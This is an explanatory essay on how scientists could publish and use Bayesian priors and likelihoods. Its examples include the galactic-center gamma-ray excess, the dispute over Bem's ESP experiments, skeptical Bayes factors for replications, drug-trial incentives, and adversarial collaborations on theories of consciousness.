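Kim, Kang and Shin (2026), in *Dark Matter Interpretations of the Galactic Center Gamma-Ray Excess*, used 30 dwarf galaxies to set limits on the annihilation rate instead. With the background model that fits the galactic center best, these limits exclude the preferred range for several of the simplest kinds of dark matter, including particles that annihilate directly into bottom quarks. For a 40 GeV particle, the highest rate allowed is less than half the standard value on which Hooper centered his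 third prior. Some possibilities remain, such as annihilation into tau leptons or through an intermediate particle. A Bayesian would have to count only these remaining versions when assigning a probability to the theory.

Sands and Hopkins (2026) suggest a third explanation in *The Galactic Center Gamma-Ray Excess and the Look-Elsewhere Effect*. They simulated two galaxies like the Milky Way and followed how exploding stars fill the galaxies' centers with cosmic rays, which produce gamma rays when they strike gas or light. This glow fluctuates over millions of years, but the standard background models assume it is steady. At some moments the simulated galaxies had an excess much like the real one, without dark matter annihilation or pulsars. Astronomers may be observing the Milky Way at such a moment. The simulated centers form stars faster than the real one and are several times brighter,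 so nobody can yet tell from them how often the Milky Way would produce such an excess.

Hooper gave "neither" a prior of 85 percent and then eliminated it by assuming that it couldn't produce the signal. If it had even a 0.02 probability of producing the signal, it would stand at 10 percent after the signal was seen. But "neither" also predicts that nobody will detect dark matter underground or find bright pulsars or X-ray binaries, so the failed searches would raise it to 40 percent, level with dark matter. Hooper's generous factor for the dwarf galaxies would still leave it at 11 percent, with dark matter at 83. "Neither" is another catch-all hypothesis, and its small likelihood matters a great deal because its prior was so large. We can see this problem only because Hooper published that prior.

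### What critics can do with a published prior

Sprenger (2017), in *The Objectivity of Subjective Bayesianism*, defends stating priors openly against the charge that it makes science less objective. He grants that scientists with different priors will reach different conclusions from the same data. But he adopts the philosopher Helen Longino's idea that a method is objective to the extent that it allows criticism that can change it. A published prior is easy to criticize, while a conventional significance test hides similar judgments in choices such as which effects are worth looking for.

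His example is a dispute about extrasensory perception. In 2011 the psychologist Daryl Bem reported nine experiments in which people seemed to sense future events, eight of them statistically significant. Eric-Jan Wagenmakers and colleagues reanalyzed the data with Bayes factors and found little support for the claim. This method required them to state how likely different effect sizes would be if the effect existed. Their standard prior gave a 57 percent chance to an effect of more than 0.8 standard deviations and a 6 percent chance to one of more than 10. Bem's average effect was 0.22 standard deviations.

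Bem and two colleagues replied that nobody expects such huge effects in parapsychology, since there would be no argument about them if they existed. They put 90 percent of their probability on effects smaller than 0.5. A hypothesis that spreads its probability over huge effects assigns less to small ones, so their narrower prior raised the Bayes factors. The factor in favor of an effect rose from 1.6 to 4.9 for the first experiment and from 0.13 to 0.50 for the seventh. Bem's side then multiplied the factors from the separate experiments and claimed overwhelming evidence. Wagenmakers's side objected to the multiplication, and the great ape experiments show why it goes wrong. Wagenmakers's side also tried many other widths for the prior and found that only one of the nine experiments supported an effect whatever the width.

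Sprenger points out that the two sides could trace their disagreement to a few specific questions, such as how large effects in psychology usually are, and that both welcomed the openness, but he doesn't say who was right. His account seems correct, and a dispute over whether *p* < 0.05 is convincing would probably have been less productive. But the two sides still disagreed after stating their assumptions.

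New data had a far larger effect. *Prior beliefs and the interpretation of scientific results* (Eidels, 2023) describes a replication of Bem's first experiment by ten laboratories. The 2,115 participants guessed the position of a hidden picture correctly in 49.89 percent of 37,836 trials, compared with 53.1 percent in Bem's study. With that many trials, chance typically moves the rate by only about a quarter of a percentage point, so the choice between the two priors hardly matters any more.

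### Objections

Both sides in the Bem dispute were arguing about a likelihood, because their numbers described how large an effect would be and so how probable the data were if there was one. The same was true of the dispute over climate sensitivity, and it is largely true of the gamma rays. *A Quantitative Reconciliation of Conflicting Galactic Center Excess Inferences* (Anwar, Pernica and colleagues, 2026) starts from two research groups that used the same gas maps and the same templates for the stars at the galaxy's center, but reached opposite conclusions about dark matter. Anwar, Pernica and colleagues found the excess with all 25 background models they tried, but whether its shape looked more like the stars or like dark matter varied among the six models that fit best. This is a single analysis by a team at Canadian secondary schools, so it shouldn't carry much weight alone, though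 specialists also say that the background model matters a great deal. Two physicists could therefore publish identical priors for dark matter and still disagree as much as before.

The natural reply is that scientists should publish their likelihoods as well, and Hooper partly does so. He calls his 2013 predictions priors, but a probability of 0.7 that detectors will find something *if* dark matter is the cause is a likelihood. This may be the better half of his proposal, because events can show whether such predictions were any good. The predictions need careful wording, though. Hooper predicted that Fermi would detect "at least several" pulsars. According to a 2025 paper he co-wrote, which Anwar and colleagues cite, current catalogs contain 3 such pulsars when about 20 should have appeared. If those three had turned up by his deadline, he would have had to decide whether three counts as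 "several". Counting it would have lowered his probability for dark matter from 65 percent to 44 percent.

Stating a prior as a number can also make it seem more precise than it is. A prior of 5.6 percent looks like a measurement, although one of the estimates used to calculate it could reasonably be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.7. Publishing a range instead of a single figure mostly solves this. Gelman and Hennig mention a deeper worry, that people who state subjective priors are often overconfident. But that can be a reason to publish them, since nobody can check an unstated probability against what happened. A physicist who assigns a probability of 0.7 to each of fifty predictions should be right about 35 times. Hooper's three predictions are too few to judge him by, particularly because each depended on an explanation that may be false.

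Published priors might also influence other people's priors. Hooper encourages this to some extent, since he expects particle physicists who know little about pulsars to rely on specialists' numbers. That is sensible for each physicist, but if five of them adopt Hooper's figures, a survey of him and those five contains only one independent opinion about pulsars. A field could reduce the problem by collecting everyone's numbers before releasing any of them, and by asking respondents to name anyone whose judgment they relied on.

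Another worry is that people will choose priors to get the conclusions they want. Sprenger quotes the medical methodologist Lemuel Moyé, who fears that claims too weak to pass as evidence will "sneak in through the back door" as prior distributions. A drug company might, for example, publish an optimistic prior for its own drug. The usual defense, which the US Food and Drug Administration recommends, is to check whether the conclusion holds under other priors. Manipulation is also harder when the rest of the calculation is public. With Hooper's likelihoods, a skeptic who wanted to finish at even odds would have to set the first prior at about 0.03, just below the range Hooper considers reasonable, and then defend it. But publishing the calculation only helps if readers check it, and a biased prior in a technical appendix may go unnoticed for years.

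Gelman and Hennig also say that researchers should explain how a choice follows from past data or serves the aims of the analysis, and shouldn't defend it just by saying it is what they believe. By that standard, Hooper's prior for the particle's mass is better than his prior of 0.4 for a thermal relic, which rests mostly on his sense of what is plausible.

### A commitment instead of a confession

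Many scientists would be uncomfortable announcing what they personally believe, and some may have no definite degree of belief to announce. *Collectivist Foundations for Bayesian Statistics* addresses this by treating a scientist's published prior as her public credence, the degree of belief she takes on as part of her job. This credence needn't match what she believes in private.

A scientist publishing a paper can be compared to a juror. The juror may have heard a rumor that convinces her the defendant is guilty, but the court requires her to ignore it, and her verdict should follow from the evidence presented at the trial. Similarly, the paleontologist Marcus Ross believes that the universe is about 10,000 years old, but he wrote his dissertation on a marine animal that scientists date to 65 million years ago. His private beliefs would be a poor guide to his published work, and colleagues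 can judge that work without considering them.

The paper calls the duty behind a public credence "epistemic cooperativeness." A scientist must take seriously every hypothesis that is live in her field. At a minimum, enough evidence for one live hypothesis must be able to stop her from treating another as infinitely more probable. In the paper's example, an imagined version of the fifteenth-century philosopher Nicholas of Cusa believes that there are infinitely many planets and that at least two have water. However many dry planets astronomers report, he can reply that they have examined almost none of the planets that exist. This may be reasonable if he is thinking alone, but if his colleagues consider it a live possibility that only the Earth has water, the evidence he gathers might never make him take that idea seriously.

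A scientist who gives a live hypothesis a probability of zero breaks the same rule, so the duty would help satisfy the assumptions of the theorem on merging opinions. What a scientist owes her readers under this duty could also change over time. Someone who left cosmic-ray fluctuations out of the gamma-ray calculation in 2023 did nothing wrong, but if specialists come to take Sands and Hopkins seriously, she will have to give those fluctuations some probability, whatever she privately thinks.

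The paper acknowledges that its argument supports only one of the conditions that degrees of belief must meet to count as probabilities, and it leaves the case for updating by Bayes' theorem to future work.

Treating priors as commitments also weakens some of Hooper's reasons for publishing them. He wants to stop scientists from fooling themselves and to let outsiders learn what experts think. But a physicist could update her public credence perfectly while her private opinion, which may decide what she works on next, never changes. Outsiders would learn what she is prepared to defend, and might mistake that for what she would bet on. Critics would still benefit, because they could hold her to a published number whether or not she believes it, and that may be enough for settling arguments between laboratories.

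### When a result goes against its authors

Readers who know what researchers expected have to decide whether that should affect how much weight they give the results. Eidels imagines two scientists, Alex, who has published a dozen papers supporting theory A, and Bea, who has published about as many supporting theory B. Each then completes an equally rigorous experiment that supports A. Eidels leaves open whether Bea's result should count for more. It seems unfair to give the same result more weight because it came from her laboratory, yet there is something compelling about a scientist reporting evidence against her own life's work.

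Bayes' theorem gives a fairly clear answer once we specify how the scientists' hopes might affect their reports. Suppose an experiment points to the correct theory 80 percent of the time. If both scientists report whatever they find, each result has a Bayes factor of 4 in favor of A, and their beliefs are irrelevant. Now suppose that when either scientist gets an unwelcome result, they reanalyze it and half the time end up with the result they hoped for.

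| | Chance of reporting support for A if A is true | If B is true | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either scientist, reporting honestly | 80% | 20% | 4 |
| Alex, who wants A | 90% | 60% | 1.5 |
| Bea, who wants B | 40% | 10% | 4 |

Bea's result in favor of A can be taken at face value, so it deserves more weight than Alex's. She hoped A was false, which might have led her to hide such a result but not to exaggerate it, whereas some of Alex's reports in favor of A began as results against it. Bea may still need more evidence than Alex before she accepts A, since she starts from a lower prior, but other readers needn't share her posterior.

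If readers trust results more when they are unwelcome to the scientist who reports them, a scientist who hopes to prove A has a reason to say beforehand that she expects B, even if she doesn't. The team that replicated Bem's experiment had its main investigators fill in a questionnaire about belief in the paranormal, and Eidels notes that such reports can be biased. He suggests judging scientists by their publications instead, perhaps with the help of AI. A long publication record is harder to fake than a questionnaire, but it includes only the papers a scientist chose to publish, so it may partly reflect the habit of suppressing unwelcome results that readers were worried about.

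Some journals offer a more direct remedy, the registered report, in which they review a study's plan before anyone collects data. If the plan fixes the analysis, Alex can't rework an unwelcome result without someone noticing. His experiment then has a Bayes factor of 4, like Bea's, and readers no longer need to know what either of them hoped for.

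## Reporting results to readers with different priors

A research team rarely knows what its readers believe, so it has to report its results in a form that people with different priors can use. Suppose a trial finds that a new drug lowers blood pressure by 6 points, with a standard error of 2. A second team repeats the trial and finds a drop of 5 points, with the same standard error. The results are 3 and 2.5 standard errors from zero.

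### Reporting only the evidence

The simplest approach is to report the likelihood without a prior. If the errors are normal, "6 ± 2" already gives the likelihood. It implies, for example, that the first result was 90 times as probable if the true effect is exactly 6 as it was if the drug does nothing.

But hardly anyone predicts an effect of exactly 6. The usual hypothesis is that the drug has some effect, and as in the dispute over Bem's experiments, someone has to say how large that effect is likely to be. Pawel and Held (2021), in *The sceptical Bayes factor for the assessment of replication success*, use a common choice, a bell curve centered on zero. If the variance of this curve is *g* times the squared standard error, a result *z* standard errors from zero has a Bayes factor in favor of an effect of

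$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+g}}\;\exp\left(\frac{g}{1+g}\cdot\frac{z^2}{2}\right)$$

For the first trial, this gives:

| Standard deviation of the effects expected if the drug works | Bayes factor for an effect |
|---|---|
| 1 point | 2.2 |
| 2 points | 6.7 |
| 5.7 points | 18 |
| 20 points | 8.6 |
| 200 points | 0.9 |

In the last row, the same data count slightly against the drug. A standard deviation of 200 points means that the drug, if it works at all, will probably change blood pressure by more than 100 points, which could easily kill the patient. A drop of 6 points fits that prediction poorly. Statisticians call this the Jeffreys–Lindley paradox. A Bayes factor of 18 is the most that any bell curve centered on zero can give here, so a team that reports only this number has chosen the most favorable such prior without saying so. Readers with other priors still need the 6 ± 2 to work out their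 own Bayes factors.

### Skeptics and enthusiasts

A team can also choose several priors and report the posterior for each. The statisticians Robert Kass and Joel Greenhouse recommended this for clinical trials in 1989, and David Spiegelhalter, Laurence Freedman and Mahesh Parmar developed it in the 1990s with skeptical and enthusiastic priors. For the blood pressure drug, a skeptical prior could be a bell curve centered on zero with a standard deviation of 3, which leaves about a 5 percent chance of a drop of 5 points or more. An enthusiastic prior could have the same width but be centered on 5, which leaves about a 5 percent chance that the drug does no good. If doctors would prescribe the drug only for a drop of at least 3 points, the probabilities that it is worth prescribing are:

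| Reader | Before | After the first trial | After both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enthusiast | 75% | 95% | 97% |
| Skeptic | 16% | 76% | 88% |
| Harsher skeptic (standard deviation of 1) | 0.1% | 2% | 8% |

This is easy to read and helps the organizers decide when to stop a trial. They have a good reason to stop and give everyone the drug if even the skeptic is convinced, or to stop and try something else if even the enthusiast has given up.

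Using a harsher skeptical prior shows the weakness of this method. Whoever writes the report chooses how skeptical the prior is, so a team that wants to look convincing can choose a mild one.

### Working backward to the prior

A team can calculate how skeptical a reader's prior would have to be for the reader to remain unconvinced, rather than choose a skeptical prior itself. The statistician I. J. Good proposed running Bayes' theorem backward in this way in 1950. He thought people often know what would convince them better than they know their own priors. Readers can then judge whether the prior they would need to remain unconvinced is reasonable.

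Pawel and Held turn this into a test for replications. For the blood pressure trials it works as follows:

1. Choose a Bayes factor that would be convincing, such as 10.
2. Find the skeptic for whom the first trial gives exactly 10. Her bell curve has a standard deviation of about 2.5 points. This is the prior she would have if she had started with no opinion and then seen an imaginary study, about five eighths the size of the first trial, that found an effect of exactly zero.
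3. Compare her with an advocate, who takes the first trial at face value and so expects 6 ± 2.
4. Call the replication a success if it favors the advocate over the skeptic by at least 10.

The replication favors the advocate by a factor of only 3.5, so it fails. If the required factor is 3, the skeptic has to be harder to convince, and the replication succeeds because it favors the advocate by a factor of 7.4. The highest required factor at which it succeeds is about 5.2. Pawel and Held call this the skeptical Bayes factor, but they write it as the reciprocal, 1/5.2.

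The replication Bayes factor, which compares the advocate with someone who expects no effect at all, would be 15 for the same data. The difference between this and the skeptical Bayes factor matters most when a replication is huge. If a replication with a million patients showed that the drug lowers blood pressure by half a point, the replication Bayes factor would strongly favor the advocate, even though he had expected a drop of 6 points. The replication would not be a success under the skeptical Bayes factor.

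Consonni and Egidi (2024), in *Assessing replication success via skeptical mixture priors*, object that even unlimited replication data can't settle the matter between the skeptic and the advocate. If an enormous replication showed that the true effect was exactly 5, the advocate would lead the skeptic in step 2 by a factor of only about 8, short of 10. This seems acceptable in a method for judging whose expectations were better, since both had thought 5 was possible, but it would be a serious fault in a test of whether the drug works.

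They also object that the skeptic may be unrealistic. The skeptic in step 2 would have given only a 6 percent chance to a first result at least 6 away from zero. Consonni and Egidi suggest a skeptic who gives some probability to exactly no effect and spreads the rest widely. A reader who puts 48 percent on no effect, and the rest on a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5.7, also gets a Bayes factor of 10 from the first trial. By their measure of surprise, the 6 percent becomes 17 percent. This reader is also more like real skeptics, who tend to say that the drug probably does nothing.

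### Scoring priors by their predictions

Gelman and Hennig wrote that subjective priors can't be falsified, because a person has to set them before seeing the data. Bayesian Spectacles' *How to Evaluate a Subjective Prior Objectively* replies that each prior over effect sizes makes predictions, so two people's priors can be tested against each other like any other hypotheses. The result of the first blood pressure trial was 3.8 times as probable under the enthusiast's prior as under the milder skeptic's.

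The post's main example is an experiment by Emily Rosa, who was nine when she designed it. Practitioners of therapeutic touch say they can feel a "human energy field" above a patient's skin. Fifteen of them put their hands through a screen and guessed which hand Rosa was holding her own hand above. They were right in 70 of 150 attempts, slightly worse than guessing. The post compares the hypothesis of pure guessing with three imaginary proponents:

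| Proponent | Expected success rate | Bayes factor in favor of guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | Above 50%, and probably close to it | 5 |
| Visitor from Mars | Anything from 0 to 100% | 7 |
| Optimist | Above 50%, and probably near 75% | 26 |

Dividing one proponent's Bayes factor by another's compares the two directly. The conservative's prior predicted the data about 5 times as well as the optimist's, so someone who had considered the two equally probable would now give the conservative a probability of 84 percent.

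A good score can be misleading. The Martian beat the optimist by 3.7, partly because he didn't know what the theory of therapeutic touch predicted and so allowed for success rates below 50 percent, which no believer would expect.

The statistician Christian Robert has also argued against scoring priors in this way, because the Bayes factor between two such priors approaches a limit however much data arrives. In the blood pressure example, the second trial raises the Bayes factor favoring the enthusiast over the skeptic only from 3.8 to 3.9, and if the true effect is 5.5, it will never get much beyond 5. Robert also warns against picking the winning prior and then using it to analyze the same data, which would count the data twice. Bayesian Spectacles accepts both points and recommends the score only as a record of who predicted better.

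### Why expert Bayesians disagree

In *Discussion points for Bayesian inference*, Aczel, Hoekstra and colleagues tried to find out why there is no standard way to do and report a Bayesian analysis. The 12 authors, who include Gelman and Wagenmakers, answered a questionnaire and compared their views. They mostly agreed that a report should give the model, the priors and a check of how much the conclusion depends on them. They also suggested using a skeptic's prior, a believer's prior and a personal one.

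They disagreed about more basic matters, including when to test whether an effect exists and when to estimate its size. This choice can change the answer a great deal. After the first blood pressure trial, the milder skeptic gives a 99 percent probability that the drug lowers blood pressure. Another skeptic starts with a 90 percent probability that the drug does exactly nothing and spreads the other 10 percent over the milder skeptic's bell curve. For her, the trial gives a Bayes factor of 12.5 in favor of an effect, which raises her probability of an effect from 10 percent to 58 percent. Both skeptics expected an effect of about zero, but only the second gave any probability to an effect of exactly zero. An effect of exactly zero is plausible for therapeutic touch, but less plausible for a drug known to act on the heart.

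Some of the 12 think that priors meant to be uninformative are unrealistic, while others consider them suitable for estimation. One favors standard thresholds for Bayes factors, partly because journals already use them. Others reply that the same Bayes factor can justify different decisions, depending on the consequences of a mistake. A regulator couldn't decide whether to approve a migraine drug from a Bayes factor of 10 alone. Much of the disagreement therefore seems to be about whether an analysis should provide a measure of evidence, an estimate or a decision, and agreeing on a prior wouldn't resolve that.

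### What a costly trial reveals about its sponsor

A regulator might like to know what a drug company really believes about its product, but a company has every reason to exaggerate. Bates, Jordan and colleagues (2024), in *Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science*, point out that its spending is more informative. Suppose a trial costs *C* and approval is worth *R*. A company that wants to make money will run the trial only if it thinks its chance of approval is at least *C*/*R*. If an ineffective drug has at most a probability τ of passing, then by the company's own prior

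$$P(\text{ineffective}\mid\text{approved})\;\le\;\frac{\tau}{C/R}=\frac{\tau R}{C}$$

The regulator doesn't need a prior of its own, and it never has to ask for the company's.

Bates and colleagues estimate that the final trials cost about $50 million. The US Food and Drug Administration usually wants two successful trials, and an ineffective drug has about a 2.5 percent chance of passing each, or 0.06 percent for both. If approval is worth $1 billion, at most about 1 percent of approved drugs should be ineffective. If it is worth $10 billion, the limit is about 12 percent. At $100 billion there is no limit, because a company could expect to profit from testing a drug it knew was ineffective. They conclude that the agency could relax its standard for ordinary drugs and should tighten it for the most lucrative ones.

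The company's prior could be too optimistic, but Bates and colleagues prove a similar result for companies with mistaken priors, or none. As long as the companies as a group don't expect to lose money on their trials, false approvals must stay below the same limit. The model also assumes that an ineffective drug earns as much as an effective one. In practice it earns less, because of lawsuits and reluctant insurers, so the real share of ineffective drugs may be lower.

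The idea is harder to apply to university research. With the usual 5 percent threshold, the formula gives no protection once a published result is worth more than 20 times what the study cost the researcher, which could easily be true of a cheap online survey.

### Committing to predictions in advance

In an adversarial collaboration, scientists with opposing theories design an experiment together and say beforehand what each theory predicts. *Accelerating Scientific Progress Through Bayesian Adversarial Collaboration* (Corcoran, Hohwy and Friston, 2023) argues that the method has been slow to catch on in neuroscience because people expect each experiment to refute a theory. Corcoran and colleagues would rather use Bayesian model comparison to keep a running score of the evidence for each theory, so that an informative but indecisive experiment still counts.

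A consortium called INTREPID plans to use this scheme for three theories of consciousness. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness* (Robinson, Corcoran and colleagues, 2025) describes one of its experiments. People watch a moving pattern that makes a stationary target seem to vanish. In one condition, they then look toward where it was. In the other, they keep their eyes still while the display moves, giving the eye the same input. The active inference theory confidently predicts that the target will reappear sooner when people move their eyes. The other two theories less confidently predict either the same result or no difference.

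The confidence attached to a prediction matters because it is a likelihood. Suppose the first theory gives the earlier reappearance a probability of 0.9 and a rival gives it 0.6. If it happens, the Bayes factor in favor of the first theory is only 1.5. If it doesn't, the factor against that theory is 4. A bold prediction can therefore hurt a theory much more than it can help when a rival also gives the outcome a substantial probability. The consortium intends to combine the results of all its experiments before judging any theory, and in December 2025 it was still collecting data for this experiment.

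### A test of two theories of consciousness

The best-known adversarial collaboration in the field used pass-or-fail predictions instead. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reports brain activity recorded from 256 people while they looked at faces, objects and letters. Integrated information theory ties consciousness to a network that influences itself, probably at the back of the cortex. Global neuronal workspace theory ties it to the broadcasting of information across the brain, with a central role for the prefrontal cortex, at the front. Supporters of both theories agreed on the predictions in advance, and neutral teams collected and analyzed the data.

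| Question | Integrated information theory | Global neuronal workspace theory |
|---|---|---|
| Where can researchers detect what a person is seeing? | At the back, as predicted | At the front for the kind of image, but mostly not for the direction it faced |
| What happens while the image stays on? | Activity at the back lasted as long as the image, but at only 25 of 657 electrodes | The front responded when the image appeared but not, as predicted, when it vanished |
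| Which regions work in step? | The predicted lasting synchrony at the back was missing | The predicted link to the front appeared only in additional analyses |

Ferrante and colleagues declined to say which theory the evidence favored and invited readers to weigh it themselves. They had calculated Bayes factors for many individual findings, but had no agreed way to combine these into a judgment on the theories, and they said one was urgently needed.

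Such a calculation would have needed numbers that nobody had fixed. Both theories have a mathematical or computational core and a separate claim about where in the brain it operates, and the experiment tested mainly the second. Suppose a supporter of the workspace theory thinks that, if the core is right, there is still a 30 percent chance that the claim about the prefrontal cortex is wrong. The missing response then can't lower her odds on the core by more than a factor of about 3. A critic who thinks the core and the claim are either both right or both wrong would lower them much further. If both had published their percentages beforehand, readers could at least have seen why they disagreed.

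The project ran into the "same sharp-elbowed conflicts" (The New York Times, 2025) it was meant to avoid. In 2023, after the first results came out, more than 100 researchers signed a letter calling integrated information theory pseudoscience. PsyPost's *Consciousness remains a mystery after major theory showdown* describes that year as a low point. Supporters of integrated information theory took the final results as support for their view that the back of the cortex is enough for consciousness. According to *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, supporters of global workspace theory have also published their own interpretation of the data.

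Even a clear win would have shown only which of the two theories was better. PsyPost mentions a review of 22 biological theories of consciousness and a broader count of more than 200. *Methodological issues in consciousness research* objects that such projects are too slow and expensive to cover them all, and that theorists may revise their theories instead of giving them up.

### Whether anyone changes their mind

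In *Adversarial Collaboration*, a lecture on the practice he had championed since 2001, Kahneman said, "People don't change their minds." In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) asked 29 scholars from 13 adversarial collaborations whether they or their adversaries had changed their minds. Ten reported some change, 7 reported none and 12 said it was complicated. One of them objected to the question, saying that "Scientists' priors are not relevant for science!"

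None of the 29 said that the results favored the other side more than their own, and five complained that their adversary hadn't changed enough. Some of this is probably motivated reasoning, but an arbiter who had overseen several of these projects said the results so far hadn't justified a complete change of mind. Nobody can calculate how far each side should have updated without a record of how confident it was in its predictions. Isch and colleagues also heard only from people whose projects had reached or nearly reached publication, so the worst failures are probably missing.

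A more encouraging case is the Transparent Psi Project, the large replication of Bem's first experiment. *The replication crisis has led to positive structural, procedural, and community changes* credits it with bringing believers and critics of extrasensory perception closer to an agreed conclusion. The project had a simple question and an enormous amount of data, and research on theories of consciousness lacks both.

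The scholars in Isch and colleagues' survey were doing the experiments themselves, and readers with less at stake may change their beliefs more readily. McDiarmid's psychologists changed their beliefs substantially after reading about failed replications, but he was studying the effect of the results, not of how they were reported. The blood pressure trials would make a simple test of the effect of reporting. Researchers could ask doctors for their priors, then randomly assign them to three groups and show one only the estimates and standard errors, another the Bayes factors, and the third the table of skeptics and enthusiasts. They could then see which group's answers came closest to what Bayes' theorem required.
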